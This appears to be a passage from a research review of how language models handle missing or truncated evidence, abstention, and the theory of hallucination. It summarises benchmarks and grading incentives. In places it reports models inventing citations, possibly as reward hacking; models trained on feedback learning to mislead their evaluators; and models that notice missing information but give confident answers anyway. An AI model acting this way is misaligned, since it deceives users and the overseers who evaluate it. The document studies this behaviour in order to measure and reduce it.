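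Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDocDataSet*, include questions about facts that a later statement replaces. In their example, the parties move a delivery deadline from June 1 to July 15, and the correct answer is July 15. They built 50 fictional scenarios. Each has conversations among three to five people over at least six months, and three to five documents of 20,000–50,000 tokens compiled from US court opinions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 160 questions from eight of the scenarios, including 32 about replaced facts.

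The model scored 0.314 on those 32 questions when it received 4,096 tokens and 0.329 when it received up to 60,000. It scored 0.367 when a search selected passages from both the conversations and the documents. Searching the documents alone gave 0.233, probably because many of the updates were in the conversations.

These are F1 scores, which measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so they are a weak test of whether the model gave the current fact. "The delivery deadline is June 1" scores 0.6 against "The delivery deadline is July 15", because three of the five words that count are the same. A model that always gave the old date could get a fairly high score.

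### A test in which 4,096 tokens nearly matched 60,000

Judging by the overall results from MemoryDocDataSet, truncation seems to hardly matter. Across all 160 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 of 0.317 with 4,096 tokens of input and 0.323 with up to 60,000. It was also better at abstaining with the shorter input. On 32 questions that rested on a false premise or had no answer in the material, it abstained correctly 94 per cent of the time with 4,096 tokens and 84 per cent with up to 60,000.

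Xie and colleagues conclude that a larger context window is no substitute for retrieval, and that reading more text makes the model more likely to invent answers. The result counts against the idea that adding text always helps. But the abstention figures, 30 questions and 27, differ by only three, which could easily be chance.

The comparison is between a severe cut and a milder one, because the longer input was also incomplete in most cases. A scenario had four documents on average, or 80,000 to 200,000 tokens before the conversations were added, so a 60,000-token limit would typically have left out at least a quarter of the document text.

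The questions, too, may have depended less on the documents than Xie and colleagues intended. The conversations often paraphrased the documents, and a system that searched only the conversations scored 0.341 overall, higher than the score for either truncated input. The reference answers were also uncertain. Most of the test questions were meant to require both a conversation and a document, and even a judge model with lenient instructions accepted only 44 per cent of the answers to questions of that type.

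On the 23 questions that needed only a document, the model scored 0.339 with 4,096 tokens and 0.318 with 60,000, but 0.475 when a search covered both the documents and the conversations. That search returned just ten chunks, so the model did better with a small amount of relevant text than with a much longer opening. The group of questions is small, but the result fits the formula, in which c depends on whether the needed passage reaches the model rather than on the number of tokens.

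### When a cut costs little

A page limit does no harm when documents are short enough to fit within it. Besides the public PDFs, Pottanigari and colleagues tested 1,447 support articles from a company's internal collection, and all but two had 50 pages or fewer. Leaving out the questions about the two longer articles changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The same limit can still ruin answers about longer documents, such as annual reports.

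A model can also answer correctly after a long document is cut, provided the answer is near the beginning and nothing later changes it. When Khan and T placed the evidence 100 tokens from the start, the version of Laya trained on long documents was right 67 per cent of the time, whether the document had 400 tokens or 2,000. The software removed up to 1,600 tokens, all irrelevant, from the longest documents.

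Some tasks need only the opening. Verberne and colleagues describe how medical researchers prepare a systematic review, which combines all the relevant studies on a clinical question. They first screen papers by title and abstract, then read the full text of those that pass to make the final selection. The abstract is usually enough to reject a paper on the wrong disease. A company could likewise use the first pages of its contracts to sort them by type and supplier, and the complete files to answer questions about fees.

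Before relying on a cut, a developer can check how many documents it affects. Khan and T recommend counting the tokens in a sample of real inputs and setting the window longer than nearly all of them. Their own labelled test texts all fit in 512 tokens, so an ordinary test on those texts would not have revealed the problem.

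## What does a model do when the answer is in pages it was not given?

The formula for the share of wrong answers used made-up values for how often a model guesses when the needed passage is missing and how often those guesses are right. In experiments, guessing rates range from zero to 99 per cent, depending on the model, its instructions and how much of the evidence remains.

### Relevant text without the answer

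Suppose the hospital group's contract opens with a two-page summary. It names both parties, gives the ten-year term, and says either side may leave early by paying a fee. A search for "early termination fee" would probably rank this summary highly, but nobody could work out the fee from it.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports at least one plausible answer to the question. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a sum of money for a question about a fee. Any other context is insufficient, including text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The label depends only on the question and the text, so a checker can assign it without knowing the correct answer.

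*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference with a question about the "Page Not Found" error. The task is to name the famous laboratory with the room that, according to the question, gave the error its number, 404. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient. A passage explaining that the error appears when someone mistypes an address or moves a page is relevant but not sufficient, because it doesn't name a laboratory.

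When a question needs several facts, the text must also connect them. Joren and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose mother was born in New York. That fact doesn't establish where Bob was born, but the text becomes sufficient if it also includes the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Likewise, Annex F without clause 12 isn't sufficient to determine the termination fee.

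### What 2024 models did with insufficient context

Joren and colleagues used three public sets of questions. FreshQA contains questions about facts that change over time and comes with hand-picked web pages. Many questions in HotPotQA and all of those in MuSiQue require combining several facts. To label the contexts, the team gave Gemini 1.5 Pro their definition and one worked example. Its labels matched human judgement on 93 per cent of 115 test items, compared with 81 per cent for checking whether the known answer appeared in the text.

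The researchers also compared the first 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens of each context. The share of sufficient contexts rose modestly between 2,000 and 6,000 tokens and hardly changed after that. This is weak evidence about a 300,000-token contract, because each HotPotQA question came with five retrieved snippets and each MuSiQue question with 20, so 6,000 tokens probably held nearly all the text. Even so, 55.4 per cent of the MuSiQue contexts were insufficient.

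Rashtchian and Juan report that the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma, an open model from Google, answered 10.2 per cent of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1 per cent wrongly with insufficient context. They don't name the set of questions, but judging by the paper's detailed results, it was probably MuSiQue. On HotPotQA, Gemma was right on 37.9 per cent of the questions with insufficient context, so it can't have been wrong on 66.1 per cent. FreshQA had about 102 such questions, and no whole number out of 102 gives 66.1 per cent. MuSiQue had 277, and 183 wrong answers would be 66.1 per cent.

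The 10.2 per cent is a share of all 500 MuSiQue questions, while the 66.1 per cent is a share of only the 277 with insufficient context, which may be harder. This difference can't explain most of the rise. Gemma gave 51 wrong answers without context, and even if all of them were among those 277 questions, its wrong-answer rate on them would have been 18 per cent.

Joren and colleagues also found that larger models abstained less once they had context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1 per cent of questions without context and 52 per cent with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 per cent and 18.6 per cent. The researchers suggest that any context may make a model more confident. However, a model should abstain less when the context contains the answer. The Gemini figure comes from FreshQA, where 77.4 per cent of the contexts were sufficient, so most of that drop could be an improvement.

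The results on the 115 human-labelled items are easier to interpret, because they separate the 52 with insufficient context from the rest.

| Model, with insufficient context | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

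All five models abstained at least half the time. Gemma gave wrong answers about half as often as it did on MuSiQue, so its 66.1 per cent error rate on MuSiQue is not a general rate, even for Gemma.

### Right answers from insufficient text

On the three public datasets, the strongest 2024 models correctly answered 35–62 per cent of the questions whose context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to stored knowledge, since the models also answered many of the questions with no context.

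Other right answers came from luck or from partial evidence. A model that guesses at a yes-or-no question, or at which of two bands has more members, has an even chance of being right. In one case, the text listed the actresses in a film, and the question was which role one of them had played in a television series. A model that remembered the series could supply the role. The labelling model also made mistakes, so some contexts it marked as insufficient did contain the answer.

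A model's stored knowledge can't supply missing answers about a private contract. The human-labelled questions are a better guide to that case because Joren and colleagues chose them to depend on the context. When the context was insufficient, the models answered only 8–23 per cent of those questions correctly.

### Instructions to reply "unanswerable"

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to abstain. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, tested this on 12 open models with up to 32 billion weights. They told each model to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, then gave it 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones.

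The models still answered 40.0–99.3 per cent of the questions with insufficient passages, and they refused up to 29.7 per cent of those with sufficient passages. The smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, had the highest answer rate, 99.3 per cent. It almost never refused, so the instruction had practically no effect on it.

Among the better models, those that gave fewer unsupported answers often refused more of the questions they had enough evidence to answer. Qwen3-14B answered 40.7 per cent of the questions with insufficient passages and refused 27.0 per cent of those with sufficient passages. The larger Qwen3-32B answered 48.7 per cent and refused 11.7 per cent. The smaller model wasn't clearly better at recognising missing evidence, and may just have been more reluctant to answer.

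Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found a very different result when testing three models of 3.8 to 8 billion weights. When given five passages that did not contain the answer and told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 1 per cent of the questions. Even without that instruction, they answered fewer than 4 per cent in five of the six combinations of model and question set.

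Much of the difference probably comes from how many of the supporting passages were removed. Setiawan removed every passage that supported the answer, whereas in many of their tests Chen and colleagues removed only one of several, leaving some of the evidence. Setiawan's software also made the model choose between "answer" and "abstain" in every reply, which may have contributed. Neither experiment shows how much each factor mattered. A contract that is missing Annex F but still has clause 12 is closer to Chen and colleagues' tests, in which the models often guessed.

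### How newer and larger models compare

Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, tested 13 models, including several from leading companies, on 614 questions. Physicians wrote the questions from the referrals, without seeing the radiology reports, and the reports did not answer 154 of them. These gaps are more natural than ones created by deleting a passage. Because the reports are short, the test separates the decision to answer from the difficulty of finding something in a long file.

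| Model | Answered when the report had no answer | Declined when it had one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.2% | 5.7% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 22.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.0% | 13.0% |

The 13 models' rates of unsupported answers ranged from 11.7 to 26.0 per cent, well below those in Chen and colleagues' test. The newest models did not have the lowest rates, though the gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 4.5 is small enough to be due to chance.

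Sinha and McDonald also tried adding an example to the prompt, which made the models more cautious but no better at telling which questions to decline. The example paired a question about gallbladder stones with a report describing a bile-duct stone in a patient whose gallbladder had been removed, and showed that the right response was to abstain. Across the 13 models, this reduced unsupported answers by a net 55, mostly from one model. But the models also withdrew 272 answers to questions that the reports did answer, and three-quarters of those answers had been at least fairly accurate.

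*EarthRecord* (2026) tested still newer models on a different task, answering questions about land change from satellite images. Twelve questions came with too little evidence to answer them, and each model attempted these in 36 runs. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, while Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only 5.

Astra had a perfect score, but it often abstained on other questions. On 41 questions that required recognising something with the help of a map, it abstained in 58.5 per cent of runs and was right in 98.0 per cent of the rest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 abstained in 8.9 per cent and was right in 75.9 per cent of the rest. Across all runs, Astra was right in about 41 per cent and wrong in about 1 per cent, while Sonnet was right in about 69 per cent and wrong in about 22 per cent. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

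Newer models don't always abstain less when they receive retrieved text. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), GPT-5 mini's rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 43.0 to 70.3 per cent when it could use a search, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 3.7 to 71.3 per cent. This may be partly because the models became less likely to deny a question's premise instead of admitting a gap. Across all the models, such denials fell from 32.4 per cent of responses to these questions without retrieval to 13.8 per cent with one search.

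Gemini 3 Flash, which was included in all three tests, abstained on 88 per cent of the unanswerable radiology questions, 71 per cent of the unanswerable questions in *DeclineCraft* with one search, and 14 per cent of the runs with insufficient satellite evidence. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's abstention rate on one task will hold for contracts.

### When the test gives away the label

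Researchers often test whether a model or a checker notices missing evidence by pairing a sufficient text with an insufficient one. Chen and colleagues show that such a pair can easily contain a shortcut. They illustrate this with the question "When was Parasite's director born?" and two passages, one naming Bong Joon-ho as the director and one giving his year of birth.

- Deleting the passage with the year makes the text insufficient, but it also leaves one passage instead of two. A checker could do well by counting passages.
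- Replacing that passage with one about an award keeps the count at two. The new passage may share fewer words with the question, however.
- Keeping both passages and asking where the director was born leaves the text unchanged. Here the wording of the question can be a clue.

Each shortcut's score is how often it ranked the sufficient text in a pair above the insufficient one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting passages scored 0.891 on IIRC, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and a measure of word overlap scored 0.941 on HotpotQA, though neither rule tests whether the text answers the question.

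Careful construction can remove some of these clues. On SQuAD 2.0, word overlap scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were about something unrelated, but only 0.573 when annotators wrote them about the same passage. On HotpotQA, adding the same 20 passages to both sides reduced the overlap score from 0.941 to 0.510. But a classifier that read only the passages, without the question, still scored 0.743, so other clues remained.

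If a developer removes Annex F from a contract and a checker flags the shorter file, the checker may have responded to the file's length rather than to the missing annex. A fairer test would replace Annex F with an annex of similar length and vocabulary that doesn't change the fee.

A test of missing evidence can also measure something else. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) set out to test how models handle missing clinical information, but it did so by removing the correct option from 500 multiple-choice medical questions and adding one that read "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose the added option 38.2 per cent of the time and GPT-5 chose it 19.2 per cent of the time.

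These results are poor, but the models still had all the clinical facts. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), which uses a similar design for questions about Arctic science, notes that removing the right option leaves the underlying question answerable. A model could work out the correct treatment, find it missing from the list and pick the closest alternative. This is still an error, because none of the other options is right, but it differs from inventing a fee when the page that sets it is missing.

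In a separate test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept all the options and added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. With the strongest warning, GPT-5's average stated confidence fell only from 0.809 to 0.798. They treat this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but there was little reason for GPT-5's confidence to fall, because the warning removed no facts and its accuracy stayed at 82–84 per cent throughout.

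### Checking the text before the model answers

A system can check whether the text is sufficient before asking the model for an answer, rather than relying on the model to abstain. If the text isn't sufficient, the system can search again or tell the user that it found no answer. Chen and colleagues built such a check, RINSE, which combines three scores. The first measures whether the passages cover every part of the question, and the second measures whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer. For the third, a small language model reads the passages together, and RINSE estimates from the model's internal state whether they are sufficient.

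On pairs of texts from six question sets, RINSE ranked the sufficient text higher with an average score of 0.837. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model prompted with Joren and colleagues' definition, scored 0.784. The comparison somewhat favours RINSE because Luna gave only yes-or-no labels. Luna gave both texts the same label in 26–57 per cent of pairs, depending on the set, and each tie counted as half.

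The benefit was smaller when RINSE decided whether the 12 open models should answer. Their average rate of answering fell from 63.6 to 51.1 per cent when the passages were insufficient, but it also fell from 86.1 to 78.3 per cent when the passages were sufficient.

Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the text is insufficient. If that were true of 100 requests in 1,000, the check would prevent about 12 unsupported answers and withhold about 70 answers that the text could support. It would prevent more than it withheld only if at least 38 per cent of requests had insufficient text. (Some of the withheld answers would have been wrong anyway, and a company may consider an invented fee much worse than a missing reply.)

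Joren and colleagues combined two signals: a label for whether the text was sufficient to answer the question, and the model's estimate of its own confidence. The system abstained when the combined score was low. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotPotQA, this raised accuracy among the answered questions by over 5 points when the system answered about 70 per cent of all questions. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the label gave no improvement. The researchers decided against having the system abstain whenever the text was insufficient, because that would discard the right answers that models give from stored knowledge. For a private contract, that rule would discard few right answers, because models rarely have stored knowledge of such documents.

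Confidence may also be less useful for private documents. Chen and colleagues tested four checks that read a model's answer and estimate whether it is reliable. On questions about invented news events, which a model can't have memorised, the checks scored between 0.503 and 0.520, barely above chance. The study used a small model with 1.5 billion weights, so a larger one might do better.

Sinha and McDonald's system kept a model's answer to a question only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered it rather than abstaining. This lowered the rate of unsupported answers by 4 percentage points without a detectable loss in overall score, but it requires running many models on each question.

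### Sufficient text with a superseded fee

All these checks have trouble with the termination fee. The first 171 pages of the contract are sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, because clause 12 supports a plausible answer. A checker that applied the definition perfectly would approve both those pages and the complete contract.

Joren and colleagues deliberately allow this, so a context can count as sufficient even if the answer it supports is wrong. RINSE would probably accept the opening pages too, since they cover the subject of the question and contain a sum of money. The ability to search again wouldn't help, because nothing would trigger a second search.

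Setiawan tested a similar situation by putting a wrong answer into an otherwise relevant passage. For example, he replaced Tami Lynn with Anne Archer in a passage about who sang a particular song. The other four passages did not contain the answer. The three small models had answered at most 1 per cent of questions when the evidence was missing, but with the wrong answer present they answered 41.6 per cent on average, despite the instruction to abstain. In 63 per cent of those answers, they repeated the planted answer. Asking them to reason first about whether the context was sufficient lowered the rate only to 37.8 per cent.

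Setiawan's passages were false, whereas clause 12 of the contract is genuine but superseded. That probably makes the contract harder, because clause 12 is consistent with the rest of the opening pages.

Setiawan also compared each answer with the one the model gave from stored knowledge alone, and had the system abstain if they conflicted. This reduced the rate of answering from the altered passages to 13.3 per cent, but it also discarded about half of the correct answers that the models had given from good passages. Where a model had no confident answer of its own, the system accepted the one from the text. With a private contract, the model would usually have no stored answer to compare.

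A system needs information from outside the supplied pages to catch the $2 million error. The software that cut the contract can count the tokens it dropped, and it could notify the model that the file continues for another 298 pages. The model could then reply that clause 12 sets a fee of $2 million but that it has not read the annexes, which may change the fee. A table of contents listing "Annex F: Adjustments to fees" would be more useful, because the system could open that annex before answering.

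## Why do models guess in a confident tone instead of saying they do not know?

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations, ratings of its answers and tasks that a program can check. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable in a base model, and that many remain after post-training because the usual tests reward guessing. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments with newer models.

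The 2025 paper begins with a test of DeepSeek-V3, an open model. The team asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Each reply looks certain on its own. A user can see the uncertainty only by comparing replies, because the model assigns probabilities to many possible replies but gives the user just one, without its probability.

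### Writing an answer and judging one

The argument about pretraining links writing a statement to judging whether a given statement is valid. Every plausible statement on a subject is either valid or an error. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the errors.

Next, build a test of judgement. Half of its items are valid statements drawn from the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if the probability it gives that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If err_iiv is the share of items it misjudges (IIV stands for "is it valid"), then

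err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures poor calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text. When both subtracted terms are small, the model makes errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements.

The factor of two arises because each kind of misjudgement adds more to the error rate in writing than in the test. If the model accepts an error, it has given that error a probability above 1/|E|, while the same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model rejects valid statements, it has given low probabilities to statements in the training text. A calibrated model puts as much total probability on all the statements it rejects as the training text does. Only a little of that probability can fall on valid statements,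 so most of it falls on errors.

For example, suppose a person's birthday never appeared in training and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below the threshold, so the model correctly rejects the 364 errors but also rejects the true date. That makes err_iiv one half and δ zero, so the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7 per cent.

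### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot infer a person's birthday from their name. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues relate the error rate to the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once in training, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong.

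The number of facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how many facts the text missed altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The facts that appear once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. Suppose someone reads 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who are mentioned only once. New people are still turning up often, so about one in five of the next mentions will probably concern someone the reader hasn't come across. A model trained on those 1,000 mentions would have no information about the new people's birthdays. But text that mentions a birthday usually gives a date, so a model trained on that text gives one too.

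The full bound subtracts further terms, which shrink as the training text grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, the 20 per cent falls to a guaranteed minimum of about 8 per cent with a million training examples and about 18 per cent with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a training method whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum under the same assumptions.

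The singleton rate explains why base models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since those appear many times in the training data, but it doesn't explain the invented references that models are well known for. Books and articles tend to appear in several places, such as a publisher's site and the author's web page, so few of them should be singletons. The bound is only a minimum, so these extra errors are consistent with it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

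### What the bound assumes

The theory assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to make models wrong more often. The birthday result also assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written only one way and is unrelated to the answers to other questions. It further assumes that people ask about each fact in proportion to how often the training text mentions it.

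The most important assumption is that the model is calibrated. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because, if its probabilities don't match the training text, a simple rescaling would improve its predictions. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, since the training text usually gives an answer. In the formula, δ would then be large enough to cancel the rest of the bound.

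The result therefore applies to calibrated base models and does not prove that every system must hallucinate. As a counterexample, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for calculations, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in his talk about it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The journal version cites later experiments by two other researchers that largely support the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

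### Why the usual grading never favours abstention

Most tests of language models award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 5 per cent chance of guessing a date correctly, a guess earns 0.05 points on average and an abstention earns nothing. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model scores highest by never abstaining. This grading also favours precise answers, because "sometime in autumn" may be true but only an exact date such as "September 30" can earn the point.

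Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, taken from four leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, a model rates chat replies on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. A reply that admits ignorance could therefore score lower than an invented answer, though this comes from reading the instructions rather than testing the grader. The survey covers only prominent tests, and some less prominent ones include questions for which "I don't know" is the correct reply.

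The journal version compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini knew at least as much but guessed less often. When the instructions told it to guess, it answered about another 62 per cent of the questions and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points, so roughly one in ten of the extra guesses was right.

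This shows which behaviour scores best, but not how far test scores have shaped the models people use. Naboulsi (2026) notes in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a lack of knowledge and a reward for answering instead of abstaining, but do not separate them in an experiment. Developers can also accept a lower score, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini.

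### What post-training changes

An early sign that post-training affects calibration came from GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI published charts of the model's performance on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes higher-reward outputs more likely. Before this training, the probability GPT-4 gave to an option was close to how often that option was right, but afterwards the two matched less closely.

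Losing calibration isn't always harmful. Under the bound, a model that stops inventing birthdays must become miscalibrated, because it now abstains where the training text would give a date. The harm depends on whether post-training moves a model towards abstention or towards unjustified certainty. The GPT-4 charts can't show which happened, because the questions offered no option to abstain.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models abstain from answering, using 20 sets of questions that include more than 35,000 with no definite answer. In one example, a user gives the dose of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. Another model judged whether each reply abstained, and it agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Llama 3.1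 performed about the same with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion weights.

To see which stage of post-training was responsible, the researchers tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a version of the model after each stage. Training on example conversations and then on preferences between answers generally made the models abstain more often when they should. The third stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made them abstain less. The first stage, however, sharply reduced abstention when the context lacked a key detail, as it does when a page of a contract is missing. The researchers suggest that the training conversations contained few such questions.

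They also compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary assistants those models were built from. The reasoning models abstained correctly 24 per cent less often on average. When mathematics and science problems lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it and then solved the problem. Giving one of them more tokens for reasoning improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

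These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but later models can both reason and abstain. Both models in the SimpleQA comparison are reasoning models, yet one left 2.6 per cent of the questions unanswered and the other 63.2 per cent. GPT-6 Astra abstained in every run of the satellite-image test where the evidence was insufficient.

Naboulsi studied a related problem, invented citations, by asking 12 open models 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine. The models were versions of three base models at different stages of post-training. The questions asked for well-known works, obscure works and works that do not exist. The rate of invented citations was 4.8 per cent in the base models and 56.7 per cent after post-training.

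Base models are poor at following instructions and may have offered fewer citations, so the rise doesn't mean that post-training removed knowledge. Naboulsi also varied the request while leaving each model unchanged. Asking for citations raised the rate of invention sharply in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. Asking for a longer answer, similar in length to those with citations, did not have the same effect.

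Naboulsi expected that if post-trained models invent sources because graders reward answers that look well supported, the increase in invented sources would be largest on the questions where invention was most tempting, but it wasn't. He concludes that the reward may be the cause, but that the models following the request could explain the same results. Settling this would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards.

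### Noticing missing information and answering anyway

A model can write that it lacks the information to answer a question and then give a definite answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found this in two reasoning models, whose intermediate steps contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did. They suggest that the rewards used in training favour definite, confident answers, even when the reasoning has raised doubts.

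Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often this happens. They used questions that lacked a necessary fact, and had another model read the reasoning to judge whether the model being tested had noticed that the fact was missing. They then trained two open reasoning models on such questions with ordinary reinforcement learning.

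| Model | Abstained before training | Abstained after training | Noticed the gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 21.1% | 63.6% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.6% | 52.7% | 64.7% |

After training, the Qwen model still answered 36.4 per cent of the questions. For at least 14.2 per cent of all questions, it detected that something was missing but answered anyway, and for up to 22.2 per cent it answered without detecting this. The figures for the DeepSeek model are at least 12.0 per cent and up to 35.3 per cent. Getting models to decline to answer when they detect missing information would therefore prevent some of the remaining unsupported answers, but perhaps fewer than half.

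Gu and colleagues largely closed the gap between noticing missing information and abstaining. Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, trains a model to declare first whether a question is answerable and to stop if it isn't. Models trained this way abstained in nearly all cases where they had noticed missing information. The questions were problems with a missing premise rather than long documents, where missing information may be harder to notice.

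However, expressions of doubt are an imperfect signal, because some reasoning models learn to routinely write "Wait" and criticise their own work. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubt in the intermediate steps as abstention, they also flagged more questions that the model should have answered.

Disagreement between repeated answers is another sign that a model is guessing, as the three different birthdays suggest. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise.

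| Model | Right without the check | Right with it | Wrong without the check | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

(The percentages of wrong answers follow from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.)

For three of the four models, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. On a contract, the check would probably catch an interest rate that changed between attempts, but it would miss the $2 million fee, because the model would find clause 12 both times.

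In a further test, Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rules in the question. The models abstained more often as the relative penalty for a mistake rose. But when a wrong answer lost the equivalent of 3 or 9 points, against 1 point gained for a right answer, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Grading that rewards guesses can't be the whole explanation, because these models guessed too often even when the rules penalized wrong guesses. They probably also overestimated how likely they were to be right.

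### How length and citations affect graders

Developers often use one language model to grade another, which can reward answers that only look good. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), such graders tend to favour longer responses even when these contain errors, and often accept fluent fabrications as correct. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that model graders sometimes mark long, incorrect solutions as right even in mathematics, where a grader could in principle check each step.

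Naboulsi built a deliberately naive grader to test the effect of citations. It learned only from surface features, such as the number of citations, and never checked whether the cited works existed. It preferred the output of post-trained models 86 per cent of the time. When he compared answers with equal numbers of citations, he found that the grader had been rewarding the number of citations. This shows that a careless grader could encourage models to invent sources, but not that any developer used one like it.

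Naboulsi cites earlier research in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people evaluating them, although nobody had trained them to do so. If a user asks for sources but doesn't look them up, the sources may only make an invented answer look better supported.

### Which errors about documents the theory explains

The birthday result concerns facts that a model has to remember, so the singleton rate doesn't apply to answers that must come from a private contract. Kalai and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for models that respond to prompts, which can include a whole contract. That version links wrong answers about the contract to errors in judging whether an answer fits it, but it doesn't predict how often a model will make those errors or which clauses it will overlook.

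The prompted bound can also be uninformative. The term it subtracts is the largest number of valid replies to any prompt, divided by the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. A single yes-or-no question has only one possible error, which makes this term at least 1 and brings the bound down to about zero. (Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.)

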